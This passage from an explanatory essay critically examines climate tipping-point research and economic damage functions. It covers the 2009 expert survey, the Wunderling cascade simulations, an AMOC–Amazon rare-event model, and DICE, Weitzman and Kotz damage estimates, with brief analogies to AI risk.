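Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring agents while they work cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm, and that regulators should limit dependence on any single AI model beforehand. The first conclusion follows largely from their model's assumption that no review can catch an irreversible action before it happens. Some real payments and trades go through too fast for anyone to stop. But the assumption fails where a bank can hold a large transfer for an hour, and monitoring could reduce the risk in those cases.

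## Simulating cascades of climate tipping points

Researchers can test measures of bank contagion on past panics. Climate scientists have much less evidence on whether a melting ice sheet could disrupt an ocean current, because nobody has measured such a sequence as it happened. They have relied on expert judgment and on models simple enough to run millions of times. The best-known simulation combines the two by using links between ice, ocean and forest that come from a survey of experts.

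### Asking 52 climate scientists

Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 climate scientists filled in a computer questionnaire about drastic changes in the climate. *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) reports their answers on five "tipping elements", large parts of the climate system that may have a tipping point. The questionnaire defined what would count as tipping for each element.

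| Tipping element | What counts as tipping |
|---|---|
| Atlantic overturning circulation | Water stops sinking in the Labrador Sea, and the deep flow between Greenland and Scotland falls by at least 80% |
| Greenland Ice Sheet | Greenland becomes largely ice-free |
| West Antarctic Ice Sheet | West Antarctica becomes an archipelago |
| Amazon rainforest | At least half of it turns into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland |
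| El Niño | The Pacific shifts towards lasting El Niño-like conditions |

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. El Niño is a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that can bring drought to the Amazon.

The experts estimated the probability of "triggering" each change, meaning that the change begins or becomes inevitable. Kriegler and colleagues chose this event because an ice sheet might take many centuries to melt. But it is hard to observe when a change becomes inevitable, which is also a problem for forecasts of permanent disempowerment.

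Each expert considered three scenarios for warming through 2200: less than 2 °C above the temperature in 2000, between 2 and 4 °C, and more than 4 °C. For each scenario, they first chose whether the tipping point was more likely to be triggered or not. They then ruled out verbal descriptions of the probability that did not fit their view, and finally gave lower and upper bounds for it. The software checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results.

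The two bounds describe which bets an expert would accept. Someone who answers "20% to 70%" would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, would sell such a ticket for no less than 70 cents, and would refuse to bet at prices in between. An answer of "0% to 100%" therefore expresses complete ignorance. Nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities, and a third of the answers from the other 43 covered at least half of the scale.

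Ranges also guard against people's tendency to find a catastrophe more likely once someone has asked them about it. An expert influenced by this tendency could raise the upper bound and leave the lower one at zero. In the mildest scenario, 71% of the lower bounds were zero, compared with 10% in the hottest. Ranges can't correct for who takes part, however. Participation was voluntary, and Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted scientists already worried about tipping points.

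They then calculated the probability that at least one of the five elements would tip, using only the experts who rated an element as their strongest subject. One version of the calculation weights the experts equally. The more cautious version lets each weight vary between zero and twice the average, and uses the weights that give the lowest probability.

| Warming by 2200, compared with 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, most cautious weights |
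|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bounds were close to 100% in every case except mild warming with equal weights, where the bound was 86%. For warming of 2–4 °C, the experts' answers therefore imply only that the probability is at least 16%. *The odds of tipping* (2009), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release on the survey, reported this as a one-in-six chance without mentioning that it was a minimum.

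Earlier interviews about the Atlantic circulation also found wide ranges that rose with warming. But five of the 12 experts interviewed took part in the new survey too, so the agreement is weak evidence that either result was right.

### The experts' estimates of the links

In the questionnaire, experts also said whether learning that one element had tipped would change their estimate for another. The five elements make 20 ordered pairs, because the effect of Greenland on the Atlantic circulation differs from the effect of the circulation on Greenland. Most respondents saw some effect in 12 pairs, and in seven of those they expected the first tipping to make the second more likely.

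Experts who saw an effect gave a range for the factor by which it would multiply their probability. For Greenland's effect on the circulation, the range ran from 1, meaning no effect, to 10. A factor of 10 can't apply at every level of warming. If the circulation already has a 20% chance of tipping, multiplying that by 10 gives 200%. Kriegler and colleagues knew that the factor should depend on the temperature, but they asked for a single range to keep the questions manageable.

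Each link rested on the judgment of a few experts. A link was included in the results if at least four experts thought it existed and they outnumbered those who saw no effect. The published range for its strength left out estimates from experts who disagreed with the majority about its direction. Only one or two experts described a physical mechanism for the circulation's effect on the Amazon. By the time the survey was published, new research had cast doubt on one reason for linking the two ice sheets, which was that higher sea levels would make the edge of the ice retreat.

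As of 2021, nobody had repeated the exercise on a similar scale. By then, economists had used the links to estimate the cost of tipping cascades, and climate modellers had based simulations on them.

### One equation for each tipping element

The largest of these simulations came from Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*. Their main version leaves out El Niño, which may not have the kind of threshold the model assumes, and describes each of the other four elements with one equation:

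τᵢ·dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ³ + xᵢ + cᵢ + ½·Σⱼ dᵢⱼ·(xⱼ + 1)

Here xᵢ is the state of element i, from about −1 (before industrial warming) to about +1 (tipped), cᵢ is the pressure from global warming, and τᵢ sets how slowly the element responds. The last term adds up the effects of the other elements, where dᵢⱼ is the coupling strength.

Without links or warming, the terms −x³ + x pull x towards −1 if it starts below zero and towards +1 if it starts above. Warming pushes x upwards. Between −1 and 0, the pull back towards −1 is at most √(4/27), or about 0.385. If c is below this maximum, x settles near its old state, but if c exceeds it, x moves all the way to the tipped state. Reducing c slightly afterwards does not bring x back, because the tipped state remains stable until c falls below −0.385.

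Wunderling and colleagues set c to 0.385 times the current warming divided by the element's critical warming, so an element with no links tips when warming reaches its critical level. They took ranges for these critical levels from earlier research.

| Element | Critical warming above pre-industrial | Time to tip at 4 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland Ice Sheet | 0.8–3.2 °C | 4,900 years |
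| West Antarctic Ice Sheet | 0.8–5.5 °C | 2,400 years |
| Atlantic circulation | 3.5–6.0 °C | 300 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5–4.5 °C | 50 years |

The links come from the 2009 survey, with support from later physical research. A positive number means that tipping the first element pushes the second towards tipping.

| Link | Maximum strength | Physical process |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland → circulation | +10 | Fresh meltwater weakens the circulation |
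| Circulation → Greenland | −10 | Less heat reaches the north |
| Greenland → West Antarctica | +10 | Sea level rises |
| West Antarctica → Greenland | +2 | Sea level rises |
| Circulation → West Antarctica | +1.5 | Heat builds up in the Southern Ocean |
| West Antarctica → circulation | ±3 | Meltwater could strengthen or weaken the circulation |
| Circulation → Amazon | ±2 to ±4 | Rainfall shifts |

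The value of 10 for Greenland's effect on the circulation comes from the expert survey, where it is a factor that multiplies a probability. The equation uses it as the strength of a physical push, and there is no theory for converting one into the other. Wunderling and colleagues therefore multiply every link by an overall strength d, which they vary between 0 and 1. The strength of each link is dᵢⱼ = d·sᵢⱼ/5, where sᵢⱼ is a random value between 1 and the maximum in the table, or between −1 and the minimum for a negative link.

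Suppose the world has warmed by 2 °C and the circulation's critical warming is 4.5 °C. Its c is then 0.385 × 2/4.5, or 0.171, which is 0.214 short of the threshold. If Greenland tips and the link between them has a strength of 5, Greenland adds about d to the push on the circulation. The circulation does not tip if d is 0.1, but it does if d is 0.3, even though the warming is less than half of its critical value. No observation shows which value of d is more accurate. Records of ancient climates contain evidence that the individual elements have changed abruptly, but not enough evidence of how they affected one another to measure the links.

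### Results up to 2 °C

Wunderling and colleagues tried 81 temperatures from 0 to 8 °C and 51 values of d. For each combination, they ran 900 versions of the model, pairing each of 100 random sets of critical temperatures and link strengths with nine arrangements of the two links whose direction is unclear. Each of the roughly 3.7 million runs lasts at least 98,000 simulated years, so that even the Greenland ice sheet has time to settle.

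At least one element tipped by 2 °C of warming in 61% of the runs. Only one element tipped in 22% of all runs, and a cascade of two, three or four elements occurred in 39%. These figures include every value of d from 0 to 1. The paper also reports results without the strongest couplings.

| Largest d included | No tipping | One element | Two | Three | Four | All cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
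| 1.0 | 39% | 22% | 21% | 15% | 3% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 26% | 18% | 14% | 2% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 31% | 15% | 14% | 1% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 42% | 13% | 6% | 0% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 56% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

As the maximum coupling strength falls from 1 to 0.1, the share of runs with cascades falls from 39% to 5%, while the share with any tipping stays at 61%. Each row averages over all couplings up to its maximum, so these figures understate the difference between weak and strong coupling. The averages imply that cascades occur in roughly half of the runs with coupling strength d between 0.75 and 1.

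A short calculation reproduces the 61% almost exactly without running the model. At 2 °C, neither the circulation nor the Amazon can tip unless an ice sheet tips first, because their critical temperatures start at 3.5 °C. Half of Greenland's range of critical temperatures lies below 2 °C, so Greenland tips in about 50% of the runs. For West Antarctica, the share is about 26%. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one tips is 1 − 0.5 × 0.74, or 63%. The simulation's most quoted result therefore adds very little to what the ice sheets' temperature ranges already imply.

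The count of cascades also includes some coincidences. Wunderling and colleagues raise the temperature in steps of 0.1 °C and record a cascade whenever two or more elements tip in the same step. Even with no links between them, the two ice sheets would tip in the same step below 2 °C in about 1% of runs. In those runs, warming tips both ice sheets without contagion between them. This 1% is a small part of the 39%, but a fifth of the 5%. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, note that researchers still disagree on whether one tipping must cause the next to count as a cascade.

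### Why 61% of runs is not a 61% chance

The share of runs that end in a cascade equals the probability of a cascade only if the model is right and the runs use each input value in proportion to how likely it is to be true. Wunderling and colleagues chose inputs to cover the uncertainty, treating all critical temperatures within a range as equally likely, as well as all values of d and all nine arrangements of the unclear links. People who accept the model can still disagree about the probability of a cascade if they disagree about d. They should expect cascades in about 5% of cases if they think d is probably below 0.1, and in about half if they think it is close to 1.

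Treating all values in a range as equally likely has a large effect on the result. Under this assumption, the same calculation from the two ice sheets' ranges gives a 40% chance that at least one tips at 1.5 °C of warming. If the middle of each range is the most likely value and the likelihood falls steadily to zero at the ends, the chance drops to 21%. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* (2018) gives a 24.8% chance of passing Greenland's threshold this century if governments aim for 1.5 °C, with the caveat that this figure depends largely on the distribution assumed.

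The model also draws each parameter independently. Wunderling and colleagues think this is probably wrong because, for example, the circulation's effects on Greenland and on West Antarctica should be related. The same concern applies to the critical temperatures. If West Antarctica were sensitive only in runs where Greenland was sensitive too, at least one ice sheet would tip in 50% of runs at 2 °C. If the two were never sensitive together, the figure would be about 76%.

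The 61% figure also does not show when the tipping would happen. Wunderling and colleagues describe their cascades as long-term consequences that people commit the planet to in the 20th and 21st centuries, and the runs hold each temperature steady for tens of thousands of years. A world that passed 2 °C and cooled again within a century might avoid some of this tipping, but the simulations never lower the temperature.

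The survey's own figures are much less precise. Two degrees above pre-industrial is about 1.4 °C above the temperature in 2000, which falls in the mildest of the three scenarios. When the experts are weighted equally, their bounds for that scenario are 10% and 86%. The simulation's 61% lies within this range, but the range is wide enough to include most possible values.

The researchers who built the simulation wrote that it was not meant "to make predictions of any kind" and called it a generator of hypotheses for more detailed models to test. Ricarda Winkelmann, one of the four researchers, called the study "a risk analysis, not a prediction" in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Tipping elements can destabilize each other, leading to climate domino effects* (2021). But readers can easily take a percentage of runs for a probability, and some later work explicitly treats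 it as one. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) models the same four elements, defines tipping risk as the probability that at least one has tipped, and measures it as the percentage of runs in which this happens. Anyone who built such a network for the economy, the state and culture could produce equally precise percentages without having measured any of the thresholds or links.

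### Which elements start cascades

The simulation is more useful for comparing the tipping elements. Greenland started up to 65% of the cascades, West Antarctica 23% and the Atlantic circulation 13%. The circulation appeared in cascades about as often as the ice sheets did, but it mostly passed on cascades that had started elsewhere, and the Amazon was always the last element to tip in the cascades it joined.

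Some of these results also follow directly from the inputs. The ice sheets tend to tip first because their critical temperatures are lower, and the Amazon can't start a cascade because no link leads out of it. The circulation's role is more informative. It has links to all three other elements, so it can carry a disturbance from one hemisphere to the other even though warming alone rarely tips it first. Someone monitoring these elements with limited money might reasonably watch the circulation closely for that reason.

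The elements kept these roles when Wunderling and colleagues changed the model's structure. They added El Niño as a fifth element and ran 11 million more simulations, with 27 arrangements of the unclear links. Greenland then started 40% of cascades, West Antarctica 28% and the circulation 5%. The percentages changed considerably, but the ice sheets still started most of the cascades and the circulation still mostly passed them on. This is a better test than drawing more random parameters, because it addresses some of the structural uncertainty. The test is still incomplete, because the model gives El Niño the same equation as the other elements, and that equation does not suit it well.

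Links also change the temperature at which each element tips. With d at 1, the average critical warming falls by about 1.2 °C for West Antarctica, 2.75 °C for the circulation and 0.5 °C for the Amazon. For West Antarctica and the circulation, most of the fall occurs by d = 0.2, so if the real coupling is stronger than that, its exact value has little effect on these two thresholds.

Greenland is the exception, because a stabilising feedback protects it. When its meltwater weakens the circulation, less heat flows north and Greenland cools. If the circulation has tipped, d is 0.1 and its link to Greenland has a strength of −5, the push on Greenland falls by about 0.1. Warming then has to supply 0.485 instead of 0.385, which raises a critical temperature of 2 °C to about 2.5 °C. Stronger coupling can raise it much further.

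Wunderling and colleagues found that this loop probably doesn't stabilise the whole climate system, although an earlier, simpler model had suggested it might. The circulation protects Greenland only by weakening, which also warms the Southern Ocean and pushes West Antarctica towards tipping. A modeller who looked only at Greenland would see the stabilising feedback but miss the added risk to West Antarctica.

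### A physical model of the Atlantic and the Amazon

A different approach is to study one link in more detail. *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon* (Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra, 2026) models how a collapse of the Atlantic circulation (the AMOC) would affect the Amazon rainforest, without assuming that either system follows the equation above.

Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra's ocean model divides the Atlantic and the Southern Ocean into five boxes that exchange water and salt. The temperature of each box is fixed, but its saltiness can change. Random bursts of fresh water can shut the circulation down. To link the ocean to the forest, they used a collapse simulated in a large climate model to work out how rainfall and the severity of the dry season change as the circulation weakens. The forest model combines these changes with satellite data on how tree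 cover depends on rain, and adds random wildfires, most of them small but a few enormous. A region counts as tipped when its average tree cover falls to 60%.

In north-west Brazil, a collapse of the circulation would make the climate drier. The forest there tips so rarely that ordinary simulation would waste nearly all of its runs, so the researchers used a rare-event algorithm. It starts with 1,000 simulated histories and discards the ten or so in which the forest stays furthest from tipping. It replaces them with copies of histories in which the forest is more damaged, continues the copies with new random fires and ocean conditions, and repeats this until every forest tips. Each round keeps 99% of the histories, so the algorithm multiplies their weight by 0.99 to keep the final probability correct. After about 985 rounds, this gives an estimated tipping probability of 0.99^985, or 0.005%.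 The algorithm needs roughly 11,000 histories, many of them partial copies, whereas finding 1,000 such events by ordinary simulation would take about 20 million.

| Region | Effect of a collapse on rainfall | Chance that the forest tips within 200 years | Role of the circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west Brazil | Less rain | 5 in 100,000 | The forest tips only after a collapse |
| Brazilian coastal region | More rain | 100% | None: fires do it, after 68 years on average |

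For north-west Brazil, Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra report a "cascading probability" close to 1, which means that if the forest tips, the circulation has almost certainly collapsed first. It does not mean that the forest would almost certainly tip after a collapse. That reverse probability is more useful for judging the strength of the link, and their figures allow a rough estimate of it. At the settings they used, the circulation has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing within 100 years, or perhaps 1 in 5,000 within 200. The forest tips in 1 in 20,000 cases, always after a collapse, so it tips after about a quarter of the collapses within those 200 years.

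These probabilities leave out global warming and deforestation. The circulation collapses here only through random fluctuations, whereas studies that try to date a collapse from ocean records assume that warming is driving it. So neither the 5 in 100,000 nor the 61% is a forecast. The coastal result is also hard to believe, because a forest that exists today should not be certain to degrade within 200 years in an unchanged climate. The model probably has too much fire or too little rain there. Jacques-Dumas and Dijkstra acknowledge that the large climate model has errors in its Amazon rainfall, and they call their study a proof of concept.

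Even so, it exposes a weakness in the four-element network that more runs would not have revealed. In each run of the network, the circulation's effect on the Amazon is either positive or negative. In the physical model, a collapse makes one part of the forest drier and another wetter, so a single number can't describe the link. Other researchers have found that a collapse might help the forest as a whole, because it would cool the region and offset some of the warming. The experts surveyed in 2005 did not agree on the direction of this effect, and it remains uncertain.

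### Later assessments

Recent reviews mostly agree that links between tipping elements raise the overall risk. *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* (2024) agrees but allows that some links may lower it. Fang and colleagues say interactions can increase the risk substantially. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it rests on conceptual networks like the one by Wunderling and colleagues, and several of those networks start from the same 2009 survey.

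The 2024 study of net-zero emissions improves on the earlier simulation in that its percentages refer to a date and a policy. It follows particular emissions scenarios, tests nine possible temperature paths for each, and counts the tipped elements at a chosen time. The percentages are still shares of runs, drawn from 11,000 combinations of parameters for each path.

Some elements may not have a single threshold at all. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) compares tipping points in 11 cases, from magnets to segregated neighbourhoods, and finds that they are not abrupt or irreversible in every field. One example is a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When a fibre breaks, the others have to carry its share. If all the fibres are about equally strong, the first few breaks can make the whole bundle fail without warning. If their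 strengths vary widely, the stronger fibres take up the load and the damage builds gradually, with no single point of collapse. The Amazon may be more like the second bundle, since scientists do not know whether it has one tipping point or many local ones. An economy made up of very different firms and workers may also lack a single threshold, because AI might displace people at a different point in each industry.

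## Climate damage functions in economic models

Economists estimate the cost of climate change with a damage function, a formula that turns a temperature rise into a loss of economic output. Simulations of tipping cascades show how one change in the climate might cause another, but they do not estimate this cost. Governments have used damage functions to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions, and central banks have used them to test whether lenders could cope with a warmer world. Well-known estimates of the loss at 3 °C of warming range from about 2% to 9% of output, and economists disagree far more about higher temperatures.

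### A loop between the economy and the climate

An integrated assessment model joins a simple model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. The most widely used is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. Some economic models of AI now follow the same pattern.

DICE models the economy in five-year steps. In each step, the economy turns capital and labour into output and emits carbon dioxide in proportion to that output, minus the share that climate policy prevents. Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air and traps heat, which raises the temperature. The damage function then reduces output by a percentage. People have a little less to consume and invest, so the next step begins with a slightly smaller economy than it would have without the damage.

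*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version of the DICE model. If the carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its pre-industrial level and stays there, the modelled world eventually warms by 3 °C, which reduces output by 3.1%. An economy that would have produced $200 trillion a year produces $193.8 trillion, and its industrial emissions are also 3.1% lower. Damage is therefore a weak stabilising feedback in DICE.

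Economists mostly use such models to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, added up over all future years and converted into today's money. The conversion depends on a discount rate, which makes later losses count for less. For example, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $370 today at a rate of 1% a year, but less than $8 at 5%.

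| Assumption in the 2023 version of DICE | Social cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Current climate policies | $66 |
| The policy that maximises welfare | $50 |
| Damage about three times as high | $124 |
| Discount rate of 5% | $32 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $87 |
| Discount rate of 1% | $485 |

The choice of damage function also changes which policy looks best. With the standard function, the policy that maximises welfare lets the world warm by 2.6 °C by 2100, but with the higher one, keeping warming below 2 °C is worth the cost.

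### The DICE curve

In the 2016 version of DICE, the percentage of output lost is 0.236 × T², where T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius. Warming of 3 °C therefore reduces output by 2.1%, and warming of 6 °C reduces it by 8.5%. The 2023 version raises the coefficient to 0.3467, which increases these losses to 3.1% and 12.5%. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the new coefficient as almost twice the old one, but by these figures it is about one and a half times as large.

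These losses are small compared with ordinary economic growth. In the 2023 version, current policies lead to 3.6 °C of warming by 2100 and a loss of 4.4% of world output that year. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, this loss would set it back by a little over two years.

The formula calculates damage from the current temperature alone. When warming reaches 3 °C, a world that took 50 years to warm that much loses the same share of that year's output as one that took 200 years, although people in the second have had much longer to move their farms and strengthen their sea walls.

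Nobody has observed a world economy at 3 °C of warming, so the coefficient comes from other researchers' projections. For the 2016 version, Nordhaus fitted the curve to 26 studies. According to *The mortality cost of carbon*, most of these received very little weight because later studies had replaced them or their methods were poor. Some of the most heavily weighted studies left out deaths caused by climate change, and the others covered them only partially.

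For the 2023 version, Barrage and Nordhaus added up three figures for the loss at 3 °C:

| Component | Loss at 3 °C |
|---|---|
| Updated review of damage studies | 1.6% |
| Tipping points, from a single study | 1.0% |
| Judgment about everything left out | 0.5% |

The first figure comes from studies that generally omit extreme weather, social unrest and the loss of species. Only about half of the 3.1% comes from the main body of research on damage. About a sixth is a guess at what that research leaves out, and nobody can check it against data.

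### Weitzman's alternative

Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, kept the DICE formula of the time, whose coefficient was 0.239, and added a term that hardly matters at low temperatures but grows very quickly at high ones. Consumption, as a share of what it would have been without climate change, becomes:

C = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

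At 2 °C, the new term is about 0.0005 and the DICE term about 0.01, so the two curves are nearly the same. At 6 °C, the new term is 0.91 and the DICE term 0.09, which brings the denominator to 2 and halves consumption.

| Warming | DICE, 2016 | DICE, 2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 4 °C | 3.8% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
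| 12 °C | 34% | 50% | 99% |

At 2 and 3 °C of warming, Weitzman's damage curve differs from the 2016 DICE curve by less than Nordhaus's later revision of DICE does. Studies of moderate warming therefore can't show which curve is right, although their damage estimates differ by more than 40 percentage points at 6 °C.

Weitzman chose losses of 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C, then calculated the parameters that would produce them. He justified the 50% with the expert survey that also supplied the links for the tipping network. Its answers implied that about three of the five tipping elements would tip at 6 °C. For the 99%, he relied on a study of heat stress, which found that at 11–12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outdoors could be fatal. Neither finding implies a particular percentage loss of consumption,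 and Weitzman acknowledged that "all damage functions are made up".

Weitzman was equally doubtful about extending the DICE curve to much higher temperatures. Economists often estimate the effect of warming by comparing warm places with cool ones, much as mortgage analysts compared cities where house prices had risen by different amounts. He thought we could learn very little about a planet that had warmed by 12 °C everywhere from the fact that people live well in places 12 °C warmer than Yakutsk in Siberia. A warm country today can buy grain from a cooler one, and it has had centuries to adapt to its climate.

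### Fat tails

The loss at 6 or 12 °C matters only if such warming could happen. The chance of that depends partly on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2 to 4.5 °C. Weitzman read this as a 50% chance of at least 3 °C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5 °C, and found three probability distributions that match both figures.

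| Warming after a doubling | Thin tail (normal) | Intermediate (lognormal) | Fat tail (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| At least 6 °C | 1.9% | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| At least 10 °C | 0.00007% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| At least 12 °C | 0.00000003% | 0.02% | 0.8% |

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks slowly as they become more extreme. The evidence that determines the middle of the distribution barely constrains the tail, so the chance of 12 °C of warming could be 0.8% or almost zero.

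A 0.8% chance of losing nearly everything can matter a great deal because one such loss is much worse than many small ones. Suppose welfare is −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of normal. Halving consumption then lowers welfare by one unit, and halving it again lowers welfare by two more. If there is a 0.8% chance that consumption falls to 1% of normal, average welfare drops from −1 to about −1.79. Losing 44% of consumption for certain would be just as bad. With the intermediate tail, where the chance is 0.02%, the equivalent certain loss is 2%, and with the thin tail it is negligible.

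In 2009, Weitzman proved a more extreme result, called the dismal theorem. If the tail is fat enough and consumption can fall to zero, the expected loss is infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works.

Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are very averse to risk, and society is unable to learn that it is heading for disaster and change course. He also pointed out that the theorem assumes people would pay any amount to avoid the tiniest chance of zero consumption. They don't behave this way towards other remote dangers, such as asteroids.

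The example above supports this objection. If the worst case leaves people with 0.1% of normal consumption instead of 1%, the equivalent certain loss rises from 44% to 89%. Nobody knows which consumption floor is right, and the choice affects the answer about as much as any fact about the climate does.

Weitzman has the stronger argument about changing course. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that stopping emissions does not quickly undo the warming, so people could learn that they were in the tail and still be unable to leave it. If the concentration reached 800 parts per million (ppm) and emissions then stopped completely, it would still be about 650 ppm after a century and 500 ppm after a thousand years, compared with 280 ppm before industrialisation.

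Uncertainty about climate sensitivity and uncertainty about damages also compound each other. Some cost-benefit studies recommended a gradual policy under which greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of about 750 ppm of carbon dioxide. Using the intermediate tail for climate sensitivity and his own damage curve, Weitzman calculated a 19% chance that this would eventually reduce consumption by at least half. With the same tail and the DICE damage curve, the chance was about 0.1%. An analyst who kept the DICE curve and varied only climate sensitivity would have concluded that catastrophe was hardly worth considering.

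### Pindyck's criticism

In 2013, the economist Robert Pindyck called integrated assessment models "close to useless" for analysing policy. He argued that modellers choose some inputs, such as the discount rate, more or less arbitrarily, even though these have a huge effect on the social cost of carbon. He also argued that the damage functions have no basis in theory or data, and that we can learn nothing from the models about the possibility of a catastrophe, which he thought mattered most. In his view, the models' precise results therefore give a false impression of knowledge.

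The DICE results support the first complaint, since lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the social cost of carbon by 15. The complaint about damage functions is too strong for moderate warming, which dozens of studies have examined, though the evidence is patchy. Nordhaus largely agrees with his critics about the formula's limits in estimating catastrophe. In the working-paper version, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), he and Barrage put a "warning label" on the damage function at high temperatures. They had fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4 °C and thought this was enough because their scenarios stay in that range for the first century.

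This is a fair defence of the central projection, but the dispute is about what happens if the best estimate of climate sensitivity is too low. A model that calculates temperature from that estimate alone will stay within the range where its damage function works.

Barrage and Nordhaus also defend simple models, arguing that they can show clearly how costs today trade off against later benefits and that more detail would not necessarily help. They found that recent estimates of the social cost of carbon from different models are close once the discount rate is the same. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* offers some support. Its model adds up damage in four sectors, and replacing these with either of two global damage functions changed the social cost by only −18% or +11%. But using the sector estimates instead of the 2016 DICE function raised it from $59 to $80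 a tonne, so agreement depends on which functions are compared. The agreement also concerns average damage, and models can agree on that even if they all omit the same catastrophe.

Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly how likely a catastrophe was and how much it would cost. This has the advantage of making the judgment visible instead of hiding it in an exponent. But the experts, like Weitzman, have no observations of a 6 °C world.

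### Adding tipping points to the social cost of carbon

Economists have also added specific catastrophes to the models. In 2016, Yongyang Cai, Timothy Lenton and Thomas Lontzek added five tipping points to a version of DICE. They took the probabilities and the links between tipping points from the same expert survey that Weitzman used. In their model, policymakers do not know when a tipping point will arrive, and each one permanently reduces output. Including the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 a tonne.

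Cai and co-authors also changed their assumption about policymakers' attitude to risk, which caused some of that rise. The rest depends on the survey and on the loss they assigned to each tipping point.

In 2021, Simon Dietz and three co-authors estimated a much smaller increase. They combined published models of eight tipping points and traced each one's physical effects to economic losses in 180 countries. Thawing permafrost, for example, releases carbon, and the extra warming lowers incomes in hot countries. Together, the tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with a 10% chance of more than doubling it.

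The economist Steve Keen and several climate scientists, including Lenton, objected that this was inconsistent with the science. In the study by Dietz and co-authors, the tipping points reduced consumption by about 1% at 3 °C of warming and 1.4% at 6 °C. Keen and co-authors found it implausible that losing ice sheets, rainforest and a major ocean current would do so little economic damage. One reason for the low figure is that a model counts only the effects its builders include. If a weaker Atlantic circulation affects the modelled economy only through temperature, it may even appear beneficial, because it cools countries that are otherwise getting too hot. Such a model omits the effects on rainfall and harvests.

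Dietz and co-authors replied that their estimates were informative even though they were probably a lower bound. They had said in the original study that it left out some tipping points, many of the interactions between them and several kinds of damage. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad science, because a documented partial estimate is better than none.

But their result is also the source of the 1% for tipping points in the 2023 version of DICE. DICE's central estimate therefore includes a figure that they consider a probable lower bound. The extra 0.5% for omitted effects may make up some of the difference. Barrage and Nordhaus also assume that the tipping-point loss grows with the square of the temperature, so it reaches 4% at 6 °C, well above the 1.4% in the original study.

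### Learning from 1,600 regions

More recently, some economists have estimated damage from weather records. If a region's economy grows more slowly after an unusually hot year, the difference indicates how heat affects output, and researchers can apply that relationship to future temperatures. The result depends much less on judgment about what a warmer world would be like.

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, did this with about 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions. They looked at average temperature and also at day-to-day temperature swings, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme downpours. They then applied the relationships they found to projections from 21 climate models.

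"The Economic Commitment of Climate Change" concluded that by 2049 the average person's income would be 19% lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11–29%, almost regardless of how much people cut emissions in the meantime. The losses were about 11% in North America and Europe and 22% in South Asia and Africa. They totaled $38 trillion a year, six times the cost of keeping warming below 2 °C. People would still mostly be richer than today, because the 19% loss is relative to a future in which incomes keep growing.

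The DICE curve gives a loss of only 1.4% at 2 °C. Much of the gap comes from how long the effects of warming last. Suppose a permanent rise in temperature takes 1% off output. If this happens once, as in DICE, output stays 1% lower. If it happens every year for 25 years, output ends up 22% lower. Kotz and colleagues estimated this duration from data and found that a temperature change affected growth for eight to ten years. In the example, ten years of losses would reduce output by about 10%.

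They described their approach as conservative because it assumed no effect beyond what they could detect. It is conservative about how long the effect lasts, but adding up ten yearly effects also adds up any errors in them, so the method relies heavily on clean data.

The study was the second most cited paper in the media in 2024, and the American government and the World Bank used its analysis, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*. Its most influential users were central banks. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that its members use to test banks. In November 2024, it replaced a damage function based only on average temperature with the one by Kotz and colleagues. NGFS (2024) said estimated losses had "significantly increased" as a result. Carbon Tracker's *NGFS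 scenarios and the damage done* put the new estimates at 15% of global output by 2050 and 30% by 2100, three times the previous ones.

### One country's data

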